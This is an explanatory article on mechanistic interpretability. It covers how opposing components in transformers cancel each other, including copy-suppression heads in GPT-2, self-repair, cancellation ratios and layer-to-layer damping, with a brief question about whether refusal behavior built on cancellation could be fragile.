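# Neural network behaviors that rest on large opposing contributions cancelling each other

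## What it means for a behavior to rest on cancellation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which many parts each add to a shared running total that determines the prediction. Some parts push toward a given outcome and others push away from it. A behavior rests on cancellation when both pushes are large and nearly equal, so that only a small remainder reaches the output.

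Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have found opposing parts of this kind in several models. This matters for AI safety because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal that is only what remains after two large opposing contributions mostly cancel might fail under changes that don't affect other behaviors. Whether refusals have this structure and whether it would make them fragile are separate questions.

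### How a transformer adds up its answer

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input and outputs a fixed vector scaled by the strength of its response.

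None of these parts overwrites what came before; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each token as the "residual stream", which is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far. The heads within a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently, so the sum splits cleanly head by head. In Qwen3-4B, a mid-sized open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, the last vector in the stream is a sum of 1,189 terms: one embedding, 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs. (Splitting the MLPs into neurons would give far more.)

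Layers only add to the residual stream, and as Elhage and colleagues put it, "Once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it". If a head in layer 3 writes 5 units along some direction, those 5 units are still there in layer 30 unless a later part writes −5. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts clear away used signals in this way. They found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron reads a signal and writes back its negative. A large opposing term may therefore be removing a used signal rather than weighing one answer against another.

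Some newer models do more than add layer outputs together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with several parallel residual streams that are mixed between layers. Its designers force the weights with which a layer reads from and writes to these streams to be non-negative, "to avoid the risk of signal cancellation". This prevents these weights from giving two streams opposite signs, but a layer's output can still oppose what an earlier layer wrote. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not directly apply to such models.

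### Reading a decision from the stream

To get a prediction, the model rescales the final vector and compares it with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, a raw score for that token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Once the rescaling factor is fixed, each logit is a linear function of the final vector. That vector is a sum of the components' outputs, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) checked this decomposition on real logits and found it accurate to within 0.0001.

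A single logit reveals little about a token's probability. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the margin, which is the first token's logit minus the second's. A positive margin favors the first token, and a margin of 2 makes it about seven times as probable as the second.

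Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the margin out in full. Let w be the direction in the stream that separates the two tokens, e the embedding, aᵢ the output of head i, mₗ the output of the MLP in layer l, and ρ the size of the final vector, by which the model divides everything. Then

margin = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

Each term, divided by ρ, is that component's contribution, which is positive if the component pushes toward the first outcome and negative if it pushes toward the second. Gao and Gao tested the identity on a labelling task. The prompt gives Qwen3-4B a dozen sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label one more. The sum of the contributions matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats (margins are measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms).

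A contribution covers only what a component adds to the output directly, not what it causes later components to add, which can be the larger share. Removing a component from the final vector also changes ρ, so its contribution is an imperfect guide to the effect of removing it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For attention heads, estimates made with ρ held fixed differed from the true direct effect by about half its size on average. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without dividing by ρ.

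### The cancellation ratio

Add up all the positive contributions to a margin and call the total P. Add up the sizes of all the negative ones and call that N. The margin is P − N, and the cancellation ratio is

(P + N) / |P − N|

Suppose one component of a network contributes +12 to a margin and another contributes −10. The margin is 2 and the ratio is 22/2, or 11. In a second network, a single component contributes +2 and everything else contributes nothing. The margin is again 2, but the ratio is 1, the lowest value possible. Both networks choose between the two outcomes with the same odds, so on that prompt neither a test of their answers nor a training objective that scores only the outputs could distinguish them.

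The ratio is well known in numerical analysis as the "condition number" of a sum. *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) uses it to identify sums that are hard to compute accurately. The reason is a bound that *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), a paper on computing coefficients from quantum physics, states in general form: if each term has a relative error of at most ε, the total has a relative error of at most ε times the ratio. A 1% error in each term can therefore shift the margin by up to 11% for +12 and −10, but only by up to 1% for the lone +2.

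The factor ρ drops out of the ratio because it divides P, N and the margin alike. Opposition alone doesn't make the ratio high. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model instructed to avoid a certain word. In the cases where the model used the word anyway, the late MLPs contributed +12.4 toward it and attention contributed −0.8. The ratio for those two terms is about 1.1, because attention cancels very little of the MLPs' contribution.

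A high ratio can also come from small contributions if the margin is tiny. Contributions of +0.11 and −0.10 have a ratio of 21, nearly twice that of +12 and −10. The ratio is undefined when the margin is exactly zero. It is therefore hard to interpret without P and N.

### What counts as one part

The ratio depends on how finely we divide the network. Suppose the component that contributes +12 is an attention layer in which some heads contribute a total of +15 and the others −3. If we count the heads separately, P is 15, N is 13, and the ratio rises from 11 to 14. If we count the whole network as one part, the only contribution is +2 and the ratio is 1. Merging parts can never raise the ratio, and splitting them can never lower it, because the size of a sum never exceeds the summed sizes of its terms.

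Gao and Gao's accounts for the labelling task show that grouping components together can hide cancellation. The average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before that +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. These three totals give a ratio of about 1.3, which suggests little cancellation. Yet the same attention layers contain two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", that write against the label the model saw most recently. Disabling all of them together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it. That figure includes the reactions of later parts, so it can't be added directly to the sum. The attention totals already net out whatever the brakes subtract directly, so the ratio doesn't reflect that cancellation.

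Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured how the same ratio, which they call "cancellation", changes when a contribution is divided into smaller pieces. In small networks that recognize handwritten digits, they divided the contribution of each first-layer neuron both into its 128 connections to the next layer and into the 16,384 paths that lead from it through two further layers to the output. With their method, both sets of pieces must add up to the same total. The ratio was roughly three times as large for paths as for connections, and networks trained from three different random starting points gave nearly identical distributions.

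Splitting contributions arbitrarily could make the ratio meaningless, since +2 can always be rewritten as +102 and −100. The split should therefore depend on which changes to the network are being considered. A cancellation between two pieces matters if a change can affect them separately. If a change only scales an attention head's output as a whole, cancellation inside that head makes no difference to how the margin responds. Comparing two behaviors requires splitting the network the same way for both.

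The size of a contribution also depends on the baseline, the reference point from which it is measured. The formula for the margin starts from zero, but researchers often start from a component's average output or its output on a contrasting prompt. Suppose the component that contributes +12 contributes +11 on an average prompt, and the one that contributes −10 contributes −9.5. Measured from the average, they contribute +1 and −0.5, and the ratio is 3 instead of 11. Both ratios are correct, but the one measured from zero describes how the margin of 2 comes about, and the one measured from the average describes how it comes to differ from the average margin of 1.5. Liu and colleagues also note that the choice of baseline determines which question a measurement answers. In the one neuron they examined closely, four "empty" baselines (a black, a gray and a white image, and the average of all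 images) gave similar totals for the opposing contributions, and only the small net contribution differed somewhat.

### What cancellation gets confused with

Redundancy means that several parts push the same way. Two components at +1 each give a margin of 2 and a ratio of 1, with no cancellation. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the heads they call "readers", which find the matching examples in the prompt and copy their labels, are close to redundant. Disabling any one reader worsened performance by at most 0.09 nats, while disabling twenty worsened it by 0.74. Redundancy and cancellation can look alike because in both cases a researcher may remove much of the network and see little change. With redundancy, this happens because the remaining parts still push the right way, whereas with cancellation the researcher has to remove matching amounts from both sides, since taking out the −10 alone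 would raise the margin from 2 to 12. A network can have both at once, as Qwen3-4B does on this task with its many readers and brakes.

Competition in the softmax is distinct from cancellation. Probabilities must add up to one, so a token can lose probability without any component writing against it. If there are only two candidate tokens and the margin between their logits is 2, the favorite has a probability of 88%. If a third token's logit rises to match the favorite's, the favorite's probability drops to 47%, but the margin between the original two and the contributions behind it are unchanged. This is a good reason to study margins instead of probabilities. However, if one component raises the first token's logit by 12 and another raises the second token's logit by 10, their contributions to the margin are +12 and −10, even though neither component pushed a token down. This still counts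 as cancellation in the margin, but only the separate logits can show whether a component suppressed the first token or promoted its rival.

A part's net contribution can be zero because the part is inactive on the prompt or because its strong effects cancel. Liu and colleagues found a neuron that responded strongly to images of the digit 3 but added almost nothing to the score for "3", because its downstream paths had large positive and negative effects that nearly balanced. Elsewhere in the same network, they found small net effects made up of paths that were all individually weak, so the net effect alone could not show whether large effects were cancelling.

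### The question for safety behaviors

A refusal is a chat model's answer declining a user's request. The refusal margin is the difference in score between tokens that begin a refusal and tokens that begin compliance. Developers usually modify a model after training it. Pruning deletes weights or whole components to make the model smaller. Quantization rounds the weights to store them at lower numerical precision. DeepSeek-V4, for example, stores many of its weights in a four-bit format. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its weights toward a new purpose.

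A refusal margin of 2 might come from a single contribution of +2, or from contributions of +12 and −10 that partly cancel. The second case has a higher cancellation ratio, which might make the refusal easier to upset when many parts of the model change at once. The bound from numerical analysis allows for this, but it describes the worst case, in which the errors on the two sides add up. If a disturbance shrank both sides by the same fraction, the margin would stay positive and the model would still refuse.

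## Attention heads that write against other heads

The best understood opposing parts are two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how this model completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences and was positive in 99.3% of them.

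To find the heads that directly produce this margin, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, changing only what the head sends directly to the model's output. Replacing L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 lowered the margin a lot. (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.) These heads attend to "Mary", meaning they take most of their information from that earlier token, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them "name movers". Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 raised the margin. These "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

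Two heads push against the correct answer in a task the model almost always gets right. This behavior makes more sense on ordinary text than on the task's sentences, where it looks like a defect.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on a large sample of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They found that it does mostly one thing, in three steps:

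1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Predictions of this kind are often wrong on web pages, but L10H7 also lowers them on the sentences about Mary and John, where they are nearly always right.

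McDougall and colleagues first checked steps 2 and 3 using only the weights. They gave the head an input representing a strong prediction of one token and looked up which token in the vocabulary would attract the most attention. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token. Then they computed what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

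A head could pass both tests and still do something else on most text. They therefore ablated everything in L10H7 except copy suppression. (Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what changes.) At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that output, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then compared the next-token probabilities with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If D₁ is the average divergence after this partial ablation, and D₂ the average divergence after replacing all of the head's direct output with its mean, the share of the head's behavior that copy suppression explains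 is

1 − D₁ / D₂

This came to 76.9%.

The figure is somewhat high, because many other heads scored above 50% under the two halves of the same ablation, so an unrelated head would not score zero. When McDougall and colleagues measured absolute changes in the model's prediction error instead of divergence, the share fell to 45%. In a stricter version, which recomputed the head's attention using only the tokens predicted so far, the share was 25%, or 61% once they allowed for related words and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression still looks like the head's main role, but the study doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

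On the task with two names, L10H7 and L11H10 depend on the name movers for their target. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these heads with the name movers' output on a sentence about unrelated people. They then measured how much more attention each negative head gave to the right name than to the repeated one. Out of a total attention of 1 per head, the difference dropped to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Neither head, then, has much independent information about which name is right.

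### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues also ablated all three name movers at once. The margin fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Changes in later components' outputs made up for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later component that reads the first one's output and adds −0.7x. The early component's direct effect, measured with later components held fixed, is x. Its total effect, measured with later components allowed to change, is only 0.3x, because removing the x also removes the −0.7x. The negative heads work like the later component. When the name movers are removed, they attend less to "Mary" and write less against it. McDougall and colleagues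 found that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair on the task.

This affects how fragile a cancelling behavior is. If x = 10, the two contributions are +10 and −7, the margin is 3 and the cancellation ratio is 5.7. If damage then reduces the first component's output by 10%, a fixed opposing contribution of −7 would leave a margin of 2, a loss of a third. But because the opposing contribution shrinks to −6.3, the margin falls only to 2.7, a loss of 10%. An opposing part that reacts to what it opposes therefore protects the margin much better than the ratio alone would suggest. It doesn't protect against damage to itself. If the second component loses 10% of its output, the margin rises by 0.7, or 23%.

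L11H10's suppression also depends on the other negative head, L10H7, which lowers the prediction of "Mary" before L11H10 reads the residual stream and so leaves it less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7, L11H10 often suppressed more in its place. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the name movers' signal in steps and recorded how L11H10's contribution changed. L11H10 responded weakly and irregularly when L10H7 was free to react too. When they also held L10H7 fixed, L11H10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. Removing one opposing head therefore doesn't raise the prediction by the full amount that the head was subtracting.

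### Weaker opposition or a backup

The negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair, and most of the rest comes from heads that had contributed little before. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these, which they called backup name movers. According to McDougall and colleagues, a backup head attends less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup head attends to the name more and copies it. Negative heads, by contrast, attend more to a name that the name movers copy, and they lower its logit.

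Researchers can't distinguish a suppressing head from a backup head by ablation alone, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* with a toy network whose output is y = x + f. If f is always −x, the output is zero with or without x. If f is zero while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is ablated, the output stays at x. Ablating x changes the output in neither network, but only the first contains a cancellation. Researchers therefore have to look at the contributions before the ablation, when a suppressing head already has a large negative contribution and a backup head's is close to zero.

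Because of this, backups are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one, then measured how well the ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with the name movers in place and 0.94 with them removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on at all. They set the name movers' signal to several strengths λ, from +1 (its normal value) through 0 (no preference for either name) to −1 (the value from a sentence with the names reversed). They then fitted each later head's contribution with a straight line,

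E(λ) = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants for each head. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven fitted the line, and all seven had a negative γ, which means that their contribution to the right answer rises as the name movers' signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along.

The straight lines are good evidence against a threshold below which a head suddenly turns on, but weaker evidence that all seven heads were opposing the answer beforehand. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 under normal conditions and +1 when the signal is gone, as a backup head does. A negative γ is therefore consistent with either a backup head or one that was opposing the answer, and the normal contribution, own + γ, is needed to tell them apart.

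Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may exist because each layer reduces whatever error remains in the stream's draft answer, rather than to stand in for other heads. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. If an early head doesn't copy the name, that error remains for a later head to reduce. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names on other kinds of text, and that they start copying names on this task too when given the stream as it stood before the name movers wrote to it. They also point to heads that don't fit the idea, such as those that continue repeated sequences, which don't seem to have backups.

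### Larger models

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, and when the output replaced was that of layer 23 of 32, they accounted for almost all of it.

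Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes overshooting the original value. Part of the repair came from normalization rather than from an opposing component. Removing a head tends to shrink the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller ρ, which enlarges every other contribution. By their rough estimate, this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Much of the rest came from a few neurons in the last MLP that had been writing against the prediction and did so less after the ablation.

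Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these sources exactly. On the task with two names, they ablated ten of the heads that copy the answer in GPT-2 XL, a model about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small. Later parts restored 0.97 logits: 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs contributing more, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and the remainder from the change in ρ. They then removed a similar amount of copying, about 0.8 logits, from each of six Pythia models, a family that shares the same training data in the same order. The results for four of them, in logits, were:

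| Model | Copying removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs and rescaling | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means the margin ended higher than it started. The smallest model recovered the whole loss, mostly through weaker suppression, while the 1B model did so almost entirely through backup heads. The largest model recovered about a third.

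One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Before any ablation, the suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410M model, or 25% of its margin, and 0.2 logits in the 12B model, or 5%. These heads alone would produce only mild cancellation, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.1, though other negative contributions would raise the ratios. Gupta and colleagues also counted just two suppressing heads in every model, so their figures would miss any suppression that larger models spread over many heads.

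The backup response may itself involve some cancellation. In the 12B model, the other heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits. Yet when Gupta and colleagues prevented the 34 most helpful of those heads from adjusting, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Harmful changes in some heads may have offset the helpful ones in the total, though the team hasn't tested this.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for opposition at a finer scale in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 later neurons and similarly small parts, 52 had a negative γ and 16 a positive one. Ahmad and colleagues chose these parts because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so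 the proportions can't be generalized to the whole network. Opposition of this kind therefore also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and in tasks other than copying names, although even the largest model in these studies, Pythia 12B, is small by the standards of 2026.

### Why training would keep such heads

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads let the model "hedge" against confident mistakes, which raise the training loss far more than extra confidence in a right answer lowers it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a token leads its only rival by a margin of 4 logits. Raising the margin to 6 lowers the loss by about 0.016 if the token is right and increases it by about 1.98 if it is wrong, so the larger margin reduces the average loss only if the token is right more than 99.2% of the time. If the copying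 heads tend to make the margin too large, a head that shrinks it will reduce the loss on average, even though it works against the right answer whenever the copying heads are right.

According to the calibration explanation, these heads help match the model's confidence to how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small. Most of the model's heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head, and it also stood out for reducing overconfidence. However, they also write that removing the head's direct effect leaves the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the head reducing overconfidence. They warn that the calibration could be incidental. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still said only that such heads are "apparently calibrating" the model's confidence.

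Researchers have proposed several other explanations. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B shows the hydra effect despite being trained without dropout. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which makes a model prone to predicting the current token again. McDougall and colleagues considered whether negative heads counteract this, but they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate vectors. Their remaining hypothesis is that early heads learn a crude tendency to repeat words from the text, and later heads form to correct it.

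Suppression can also help a model do its task. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied models that must list several answers to one question without repeating any. Attention lowered the logits of earlier answers, while the MLPs raised the logits of new ones. Most heads did some promoting and some suppressing, so tallying contributions by head would hide part of the opposition.

If suppression corrects crude copying, copying should come first in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this order in Pythia models on the task with two names. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and the 160M model's accuracy drops to 32%, well below chance. At that stage, the head that will later suppress the repeated name most strongly gives it less than 1% of its attention. Accuracy recovers as that head develops. Moving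 the head's finished weights into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement in the margin, depending on model size. The parallel with L10H7 and L11H10 is only partial, because they suppress the right name and this head suppresses the wrong one.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copy-suppressing head in small transformers trained to sort lists. This head works in parallel with the copying head and never receives its output, so it can't be reacting to an earlier head's mistake. It seems instead to make small adjustments to what the copying head contributes.

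Gupta and colleagues have the most direct evidence for correction in language models. They measured the margin between the right name and the repeated name after every layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the end. The models that overshot generally had more suppression, and the two tended to develop together during training. But the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead. They also only observed saved training checkpoints, and did not test whether a model that never overshoots would still develop suppressing heads.

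## How common cancellation is, and how much of it is a judgment about content

Researchers found copy-suppression heads one at a time, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for opposition across whole models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. For each token, they took the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and calculated the cosine between every pair of these vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposite, so a negative value means that the two layers' contributions partly cancel. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between adjacent layers was about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect. GPT-2 has the best understood opposing heads, so heads can oppose each other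 in a model whose adjacent layers don't.

If two layers write vectors of equal size, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one added and writes the rest in other directions. The cosine isn't a cancellation ratio for any behavior, because a margin depends on one direction in the residual stream, and two layers can oppose each other overall while both push that margin the same way.

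The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. On average, only neighboring layers oppose each other, while layers further apart write in unrelated or similar directions. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and visible in the middle layers at 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues interpret all this as "propose-and-reject": one layer proposes several candidate features, and the next layer, which has gathered more context through attention, removes the wrong ones. Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Three findings fit this idea:

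- The opposition was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, than on words such as "sustainability".
- When the team scaled a layer's write up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell roughly in proportion.
- The next layer didn't shrink everything equally. Among the 50 directions that carried the most of the previous write, it tended either to remove a small added push completely or to reinforce it by about half.

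They say they did not explicitly test the propose-and-reject hypothesis. If it is right, the opposition is a judgment about content, and researchers could use it to identify which features a model rejects.

### Replacing the write with a random vector

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested this interpretation in ten models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They took one layer's write and split what the next layer writes along the same direction into three parts, each measured as a fraction of the first write's size:

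- A (attention) is what the next layer's attention writes along that direction.
- C (co-writing) is what its MLP writes along that direction even when the researchers remove the first write from the MLP's input.
- D (damping) is how much less the MLP writes along that direction because the first write is present.

The next layer's total output along the direction is

A + C − D

and the two layers oppose each other when D is larger than A + C. This explains an odd result in the scaling experiment. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's write completely, the next layer often wrote in its direction instead of against it. Without the write there is nothing to damp, which leaves only attention and co-writing.

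Propose-and-reject predicts that the next layer will damp a meaningless vector much less than a real write. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the write with a random vector of the same size and reran the whole next layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer damped the real write by 0.502 of its size and wrote 0.257 along it anyway, for a net opposition of 0.245. It damped the random vector by about 0.43. If it had damped the real write at that rate, the net opposition would have been about 0.17, or 70% of the actual figure. That share of the cancellation does not depend on the write's content.

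They then used random vectors with the same statistical spread as the previous layer's writes. These lie mostly in the directions in which that layer usually writes (its subspace), but they carry no particular token's content. Any extra damping that they receive is a response to the subspace, and whatever remains is specific to the token's own write. The results for the six models with the strongest cancellation were:

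| Model | Written along the direction anyway | Damping | Net opposition | Share any direction receives | Extra share for the subspace | Share specific to the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | 0.245 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.204 | 0.393 | 0.189 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.183 | 0.355 | 0.172 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.218 | 0.364 | 0.146 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
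| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.152 | 0.289 | 0.137 | 69% | 33% | −2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.156 | 0.287 | 0.131 | 59% | 32% | 9% |

Between 55% and 70% of the cancellation is therefore damping that any random direction receives, 26% to 41% is extra damping of the previous layer's subspace, and −2% to 12% is specific to what that layer wrote at that token. The subspace part could be called rejection only in a loose sense, because the next layer damps whatever the previous layer tends to write, whether or not a given write suits the text.

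The result is weaker in models whose layers barely cancel. Dam and Gopalakrishnan claim that the cancellation is mostly not specific to the write, and before running the test they set a criterion that would refute this claim. One way to meet it was for more than half of the cancellation to disappear when a substitute vector replaced the write in three of the four weakly cancelling models. This happened in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, although the margins of error for the last two include one half. An earlier run had missed the criterion, but the later run met it after they corrected the comparison so that the substitutes overlapped with the rest of the stream as much as the real write does.

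By their own standard, the claim fails for the weakly cancelling models, but largely because the net opposition is a small difference between larger terms, so small changes in those terms change it by a large percentage. In Llama-2-7B, the next layer damps the real write by 0.169 and writes 0.126 along it anyway, leaving a net opposition of 0.043. It damps a random vector by about 0.143, only 15% less, but that would reduce the net opposition by 60%, to 0.017. In all three models, the next layer also damped vectors drawn from the previous layer's subspace more than it damped the token's own write, whereas a judgment about that write would produce the opposite result.

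Dam and Gopalakrishnan left out the five dimensions of the stream that are largest at every token and subtracted each layer's average write, because these can dominate the cosines. Patrawala and colleagues did neither. In the unmodified stream, the share for random directions held up in five of the six models in the table, and the share for the subspace held up in four. Dam and Gopalakrishnan therefore had to conclude, under another rule they had fixed beforehand, that the split depends on which version of the stream is measured.

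### Looking for rejection inside the write

A layer might damp a write at the usual overall rate and still remove more of its harmful parts than its helpful ones. To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan divided each write into the contributions of individual neurons. They labelled a contribution harmful if adding it raised the model's prediction error and helpful if adding it lowered the error. Harmful contributions made up 34% to 40% of the write, and the next MLP damped them at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate of helpful ones.

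This null result means little unless the test could have detected a real effect, so they added to each network an artificial rejector that removed a quarter of each of the 64 most harmful contributions at a token. The test detected it in all seven models. Measured against this rejector, any rejection by the networks themselves removed at most 0.6% of a harmful contribution in six of the models and at most 6.4% in OLMo-1B.

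They also checked whether layers damp a write more when it fits the context poorly. For each model in the table, they measured how much more the layers damped the real write than a random vector, then compared this excess between the most and least predictable contexts. The difference was at most 4% of the net opposition in five of the models and 10% in OLMo-1B. A layer that removed a quarter of the write in the worse-fitting half of contexts would have raised the difference by 100% or more.

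The strongest evidence for selective removal had been the two clusters of directions, one that the next layer removes and one that it reinforces. Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated that measurement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a write from a different token. Of the directions that carried the most of this write, the next layer strongly opposed 41% and reinforced 16%, compared with 37% and 29% for the token's own write. The two clusters therefore appear even for another token's write, although the reinforced one is smaller.

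Content makes some difference. In three models, the MLP damped directions representing unsuitable next tokens 4% to 14% more than directions representing suitable ones. Propose-and-reject predicts this kind of selectivity, but the effect is small. In another test, the MLP damped a token's own write 11% to 48% more than a write from another document. Dam and Gopalakrishnan can't yet explain this difference.

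In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed the residual stream at an early layer and measured how far it moved near the end of the model. In six models, a push toward a single concept, such as gender or wealth, had more effect than an equally large push toward a mixture of two concepts. Mixing random directions made no such difference. By their fitted formula, a push toward an even mixture of two equally influential concepts must be about 5% larger to have the same effect as a push toward one of them. Models thus seem to suppress meaningless disturbances slightly more than meaningful ones. This could be called a judgment about content, but it protects features, whereas propose-and-reject involves removing them.

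### Why closed gates leak

In the MLPs of most recent language models, each neuron has a gate that scales its output. The neuron writes

φ(g·z) × (u·z) × d

where z is the normalized input, g the gate's weights, u the input weights, d the output vector and φ an activation function. The gate is closed when g·z is zero or negative. An ideal closed gate would output exactly zero, as the older function ReLU does, but the usual choices, SiLU and GELU, dip slightly below zero. SiLU goes down to −0.28 and GELU to −0.17.

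Suppose g·z is −1, so SiLU gives about −0.27, and suppose u·z is 2. The neuron then writes −0.54 times d. If d points roughly the same way as u, the neuron writes against the direction it read. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) described this reversal in single neurons in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan later added up its effect over whole layers. In the layers they studied, 53% to 91% of neurons had output weights that point along their input weights, and 62% to 83% of gates were closed at any given token. Each neuron that meets both conditions subtracts a little of what it reads, and together these neurons shrink the stream's component along almost any direction.

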